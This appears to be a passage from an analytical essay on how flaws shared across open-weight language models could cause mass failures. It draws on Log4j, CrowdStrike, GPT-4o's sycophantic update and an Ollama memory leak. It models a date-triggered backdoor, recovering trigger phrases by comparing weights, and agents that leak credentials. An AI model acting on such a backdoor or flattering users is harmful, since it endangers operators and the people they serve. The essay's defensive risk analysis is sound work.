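Log4j is a free program that records what other software is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of packages. A feature added in July 2013 let an attacker run code on a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written message. Anyone could have read the flawed code for more than eight years before an engineer at Alibaba reported the problem on 24 November 2021. Details became public on 9 December, and the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, released a fix the next day.

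The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry. One company saw a spike in scans for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days later, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. The Board estimated that hundreds of millions of devices were potentially affected, but was surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted. It also said nobody keeps authoritative figures on exploitation, so the true amount is uncertain.

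The repair was slow because there was no list of who used Log4j, and many organisations didn't know whether they did. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on it, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Researchers found four more flaws in Log4j that December, so many teams had to upgrade more than once. The inquiry expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, which looks right so far. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that about 40 million downloads of Log4j in 2025, or 13 per cent of the total, still had the original flaw. Sonatype maintains the site those downloads came from, so its figures are probably reliable, though it also sells tools for dealing with the problem.

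OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was much easier to undo. OpenAI blamed the flattery on training that put too much weight on users' thumbs-up ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The update went out on 25 April and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder reports that the next day the earlier version was back for all free users and due back within hours for paying users. OpenAI therefore took about three days to decide to withdraw the update, but only about one to do it. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), and none of them had to do anything.

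The most recent case involves Ollama, the program for running open-weight models that SentinelLABS scanned for. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw, numbered CVE-2026-7482, in the part of Ollama that compresses models. An attacker could use it to copy parts of a server's memory, including users' messages and passwords for other services. The security company Cyera counted about 300,000 servers that anyone on the internet could reach. It doesn't say how many of them attackers robbed. (Cyera also says that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, whereas SentinelLABS says the owner has to change a setting first.)

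| | CrowdStrike update | Log4j | GPT-4o update | Ollama leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the systems shared | A monitoring program and its data feed | A software component | One hosted model | The program that runs the models |
| What set the timing | One update sent to everyone | Public news of the flaw | One update sent to everyone | Nothing, until news of the flaw could draw attackers |
| Scale | 8.5 million computers crashed | Hundreds of millions of devices possibly vulnerable | Up to 500 million users | About 300,000 servers exposed |
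| How the repair arrived | Often by hand, on each computer | Each organisation found and upgraded its own copies | OpenAI restored the old version | Each operator had to update |
| Time to repair | About ten days | Unfinished after four years | About four days | Fix proposed after 23 days, flaw public after 88 |

Two of these failures began with a central update. No central update can break every downloaded copy of an open-weight model at once, or repair them all.

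A backdoor with a trigger date would combine the speed of the CrowdStrike failure with the slow repair of Log4j. It would activate in thousands of products within about a day, and each operator would then have to find out that its product used the flawed model, choose a replacement, test it and install it. CrowdStrike was able to stop its update from reaching more computers after 78 minutes, but nobody could cancel a trigger date already built into copies of the model.

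### Copies that outlast their source

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the company 10a Labs, suggests that the developer of a flawed model would achieve little by deleting its download page. 10a Labs found 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, from which people had deliberately removed the safety training. Other people had uploaded 8,164 compressed copies of these models, an average of 2.4 each. The copies are in separate accounts and different formats, and some are in Ollama's own model library, so deleting the original page doesn't affect them.

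10a Labs concludes from the spread of copies that the models persist whatever happens to the original page. But the copies are spread unevenly. The 192 models made by one developer, huihui-ai, have about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while the others average fewer than two. Some models probably have no copies in the collection, and deleting their pages might make them hard to find.

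Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies. One of them, Triangle104, had uploaded 936, and has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models since the study. Hugging Face could therefore remove far more copies by acting against a few large redistributors than by pursuing thousands of original developers. It still couldn't remove the files in Ollama's library or on an operator's own machines.

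People keep these models because they want a model without safety training, but hardly anyone would want one with a backdoor, so demand for a flawed checkpoint should fall once the flaw is known. Copies could still spread, because some of the largest redistributors convert models more or less automatically, and a copy under another name may not have a warning attached. Developers downloaded flawed versions of Log4j 40 million times in a year, even though they had no reason to want the flaw.

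### How many products could do serious harm?

The share of products with the authority to do serious harm has so far been an invented one in ten. To do such harm by itself, a product has to be able to use tools, those tools have to be capable of real damage, and it has to be able to use them without a person's approval. If $t$, $d$ and $n$ are the shares of products that pass each of these tests, counting only those that passed the one before, the share with authority is

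$$A = t \times d \times n$$

SentinelLABS found that 48 per cent of Ollama hosts advertised tool calling, which can serve as a rough value for $t$, though it could be too low for businesses. The values for $d$ and $n$ are guesses. With $d = 0.5$ and $n = 0.4$, the result is about 10 per cent. It falls to 2 per cent if both are 0.2 and rises to 31 per cent if both are 0.8.

The applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, a site where developers share code, make a low or middle value more likely than a high one. Of 1,643 applications built on models without safety training, 37 per cent were general chatbots and 16 per cent processed documents. Products like these seldom need permission to delete files or move money. Another 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools, which might well have dangerous permissions. The sample is unusual, though, because the bank and the clinic would be unlikely to choose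 a model without safety training.

A reasonable middle estimate is that 10 per cent of the products that a trigger date would set off could do serious harm directly, with a range from 2 to 30 per cent. That is about 350 of the 3,500 products, or more if coding agents are the most likely to be given the date.

But the number of products is a poor guide to the damage. The CrowdStrike update hit less than one per cent of Windows machines, yet it caused wide disruption because many of those affected run critical services, as Microsoft points out. If the 350 included the agents that manage a large hosting firm's servers, they could do more harm than thousands of ordinary products. A product can also do harm without any tools. GPT-4o's update made it validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, and OpenAI lists mental health among its concerns about this behaviour.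 If the clinic's assistant put the wrong dose in a letter, someone might follow it. The 10 per cent excludes such harm.

### Knowing which products share the weights

The Log4j inquiry found that the organisations that already knew where they used Log4j responded best. It recommended that companies keep an inventory of their software and that the industry improve its lists of each product's components. The operator of a product built on an open-weight model could do the same by recording which checkpoint the product came from and the file's checksum, which would take almost no effort.

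Many operators have a derivative whose history nobody recorded, but researchers can now reconstruct some of it from the models themselves. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out which of two related models came first by comparing them with a third model from the same family. Their method treats a model's weights as the coordinates of a point. Fine-tuning moves the point, and suppliers who train on different data usually move it in different directions.

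Suppose two suppliers each fine-tune the same base model. Seen from the base model, the directions to the two derivatives are close to a right angle. Seen from one derivative, the base model and the other derivative lie in more similar directions, because the way to the other derivative leads partly back towards the base. The cosine of an angle is 0 for a right angle and 1 when two directions are the same. Here the cosines are

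$$C_{\text{parent}} = \rho \qquad\qquad C_{\text{child}} = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two suppliers' changes, and $\lambda$ is the size of the change that made the child divided by the size of the other change. If the changes are equally large and at right angles, $C_{\text{parent}}$ is 0 and $C_{\text{child}}$ is about 0.71, which correspond to angles of 90 and 45 degrees. The method picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent. It works whenever $\rho$ is less than $\lambda/2$, so it is less dependable for a derivative that has barely changed. A derivative changed only a tenth as much as the other one, for instance, needs $\rho$ to be below 0.05.

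In tests on 176 models from 16 families, Li and colleagues identified the right parent model 95.3 per cent of the time. They checked their results against developers' declarations on Hugging Face, some of which may be wrong. Their method also assumes that the models are already known to be related.

An earlier method does that from the models' outputs. On Li and colleagues' models it recognised 91.25 per cent of the true relationships, and 99.32 per cent of the relationships it reported were real. They had 160 related pairs and 2,400 unrelated ones, so these percentages mean that it found 146 of the 160 and raised one false alarm. That is excellent for a few dozen candidates. But at the same rate, a search of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues studied would wrongly flag about 775 for each base model. (A rate based on a single mistake is very uncertain, of course.)

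*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for models with more than one ancestor, such as merged models. The test compares a model's answers with those of each candidate, removes the most similar candidate if the similarity is too great to be chance, and repeats this until no candidate stands out. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the test found both 96 per cent of the time and named 2.1 models on average. None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the test would work on a much larger model such as DeepSeek-R1.

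Sometimes the operator also needs to know how closely two models are related, since a warning may apply to one checkpoint or a whole series. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models using only their weights. Their method distinguished between pairs with the same base model, pairs that only belong to the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen, and unrelated pairs.

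Good records of lineage save time after somebody has discovered a flaw, because operators can use them to check whether they are affected, but the records don't directly change any of the five factors. If the records are public, an attacker could also use them to look up which companies use the flawed model. It would be safer for operators to keep their own records and check them against public warnings.

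### Warning the operators

Cyera's discovery of a flaw in Ollama shows that a public warning can take months even when everyone means well. GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a copy of Cyera's full account on a vulnerability database, gives the date of the first report to Ollama as 2 February 2026. Ollama proposed a fix on 25 February. The next day, the researcher warned that users wouldn't know the fix was urgent if Ollama released it without calling it a security fix. On 2 March the researcher asked MITRE for one of the standard numbers that security teams use to track flaws. The request was still unresolved eight weeks later, so the researcher asked another organisation, Echo, which assigned a number in two days. The flaw became public on 1 May.

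The public warning came 65 days after the proposed fix, in a field that has had a numbering system for decades. A warning about a flaw in a model's weights might take longer, because people would first have to agree on which derivatives have the flaw.

A warning before the trigger date reduces the number of products that fail, and its value depends on how early it comes. Suppose half the remaining operators act every 30 days, apart from 13 per cent who never do. The share of products still exposed $T$ days after the warning is

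$$0.13 + 0.87 \times 2^{-T/30}$$

A week's notice would reduce the 3,500 failures to about 3,000, a month's to about 2,000 and a year's to about 460. The 13 per cent comes from the Log4j downloads and is only an illustration, since a download isn't an installation. But if a small minority of users never act on a warning, giving it earlier can't bring the number of failures close to zero.

Operators could act much faster if the warning included a temporary measure. If the flaw depends on the date in the system instructions, they could delete the date in minutes. This wouldn't protect a product that also reads dates in emails or documents, but it would give its operator more time to replace the model.

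The warning should also go where operators get their models. Of the applications 10a Labs studied, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama in their documentation and only 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. A notice on the developer's Hugging Face page would probably miss many operators.

Publishing a warning can also help attackers. Apache prepared the Log4j repair in public, and a Chinese security firm posted about the flaw three days after a trial version of the repair appeared. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to guess that someone had found the flaw by studying that version, but couldn't confirm it. If a developer published a repaired model, anyone could compare its weights with those of the flawed one. That would be a serious problem if a secret phrase triggered the backdoor, because an attacker who recovered the phrase could send it out before most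 operators had changed models. A trigger date would be less useful to an attacker, since most products get the date from their own software.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk in a way that fits a shared flaw quite well. The risk must come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to things such as health and safety. It must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain".

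The Act's test for which models carry such a risk fits this kind of failure less well. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission can designate other models, and one factor it considers is whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The running example is that size, but people can download an open-weight model without registering with its developer. A fairly small model could therefore run in thousands of products without meeting either threshold.

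Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties, including giving technical documentation to companies that build on their models. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must also track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the authorities without undue delay. This could work well for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model can report only what operators tell it, and the clinic may not know that its assistant's strange letter was an incident.

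Requiring operators to act would deal with this more directly. In December 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to address Log4j within two weeks. CISA had no such power over private companies, so the order did not cover the bank or the clinic. But it shows that a government can set deadlines for those who run software as well as those who write it.

Compulsory reporting might give a government access to serious flaws before anyone has repaired them. The Cyber Safety Review Board had this concern about China's disclosure rules. Alibaba told China's industry ministry about the Log4j flaw on 13 December, according to the Chinese government. Similar concerns could arise over any government that collected reports of unrepaired backdoors. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish some of the most widely used open-weight models, so if China's rules covered flaws in weights,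 they would matter well beyond China.

### Mixing unrelated models

CrowdStrike's update didn't affect Macs or computers running Linux. A company with a mix of machines could therefore have kept some work going, although its Windows computers were no safer.

Mixing models would work in the same way. Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes all its products fail together. If all 10,000 products use one model, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing them all. If they are divided equally among four models whose flaws are independent, there is about a 4 per cent chance of losing at least 2,500 products, but only a one in 100 million chance of losing all 10,000. The average loss is 100 products in both cases. Mixing therefore makes mass failures smaller but more frequent, which an insurer would welcome but the operators whose model failed would not.

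But flaws in unrelated models may not be independent. Two developers can train on the same poisoned web pages, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If a tenth of each model's risk comes from a cause that affects all four, the chance of losing everything is about one in 1,000, which is 100,000 times as high as it would be if the flaws were independent. That is still a tenth of the risk of using one model, so mixing models would still help. It would help more if operators chose models so that attacks on one rarely worked on the others, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' robustness measure could help them choose.

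Mixing weights also doesn't help if the shared flaw is elsewhere. The Ollama leak exposed servers whether they ran Llama, Qwen or both.

The main difficulty is that a single operator has little reason to help. The clinic wants the model that writes the best letters, and choosing a less popular one mostly benefits other people. Keeping a second model ready would benefit the clinic itself, but the clinic's supplier would have to write and test instructions for both models and repeat the work whenever either changed. That expense is reasonable for a bank's payment system but probably too high for a tool that summarises meetings. Hosting firms could spread the cost over many customers by keeping a tested alternative ready for all of them.

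### Narrower permissions and working without the model

Narrower permissions reduce the harm whether or not anyone knows about the flaw. If operators halved the share of products with the authority to do serious harm, the 350 would become 175.

Some limits are easy to impose. The SilentCall agents sent a user's credentials to an outsider, which they couldn't have done from a machine allowed to contact only a short list of addresses. Cyera recommends strictly limiting outgoing traffic from Ollama servers in this way. A coding agent can also work on a copy of the code, so that its changes don't take effect until somebody accepts them.

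Requiring a person's approval takes more staff time. If a coding agent runs 1,000 commands a day and each takes ten seconds to check, a reviewer needs nearly three hours a day, and will probably stop reading carefully long before the end. It makes more sense to require approval only when a command would delete something, spend money or send data outside the company, though an attacker might then look for harmful commands that the rule doesn't cover. Some agents are useful because they can act alone, so the operators with the most dangerous products may be the least willing to restrict them.

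The last remedy is to keep a way to do the work without any model. The clinic could go back to writing its own letters, and the bank could send customers to its staff. This shortens the time that patients and customers go without help, though it doesn't prevent a failure. It requires enough people who still know how to do the work, and an occasional day of practice with the assistant switched off. A bank that had replaced most of its help desk with the assistant would find this expensive.

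A fallback would also make operators readier to act on a doubtful warning. Suppose a warning has a probability $p$ of being right, ignoring a true one would cost $D$, and switching the product off would cost $C$. Switching off is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{D}$$

If a day without the assistant would do a hundredth as much harm as the failure the clinic fears, the clinic should switch the assistant off for any warning with more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. A fallback that cut the harm of that day to a fifth would lower the threshold to 0.2 per cent. Early signs of a hidden flaw are likely to be ambiguous, so the lower threshold could matter a good deal.

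### Which remedies would fail together?

Using several remedies at once helps much more if their failures are independent, as Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together only once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, that happens 10 per cent of the time, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

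Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns how developers train and design models, not how operators run them. But their main advice also applies to operators, which is that a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails when they do.

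Lineage records and warnings both depend on somebody discovering the flaw in time. On the earlier middle estimate, a date-triggered backdoor has a 60 per cent chance of staying unnoticed until its date. If it does, even a perfect warning system would do nothing, and all 350 products would do serious harm. If somebody found it earlier, the system would prevent all of that harm, so the average would be 210 harmful products. Halving the share of products with dangerous permissions would cut the number to 175 whether or not anyone found the backdoor in time. Doing both would give an average of 105. An operator who can do only one should therefore probably start with permissions, unless the chance of early discovery is much better than 40 per cent.

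All the remedies can fail because people won't accept what they involve, a weakness also on Dung and Mai's list. They use "safety tax" to mean whatever must be given up to make a system safe, including any loss of performance. An operator who doesn't restrict an agent's permissions because restrictions slow the work down probably also keeps no record of the model's origin, ignores warnings and has no fallback. The products whose permissions let them do the most harm could then have none of these protections.
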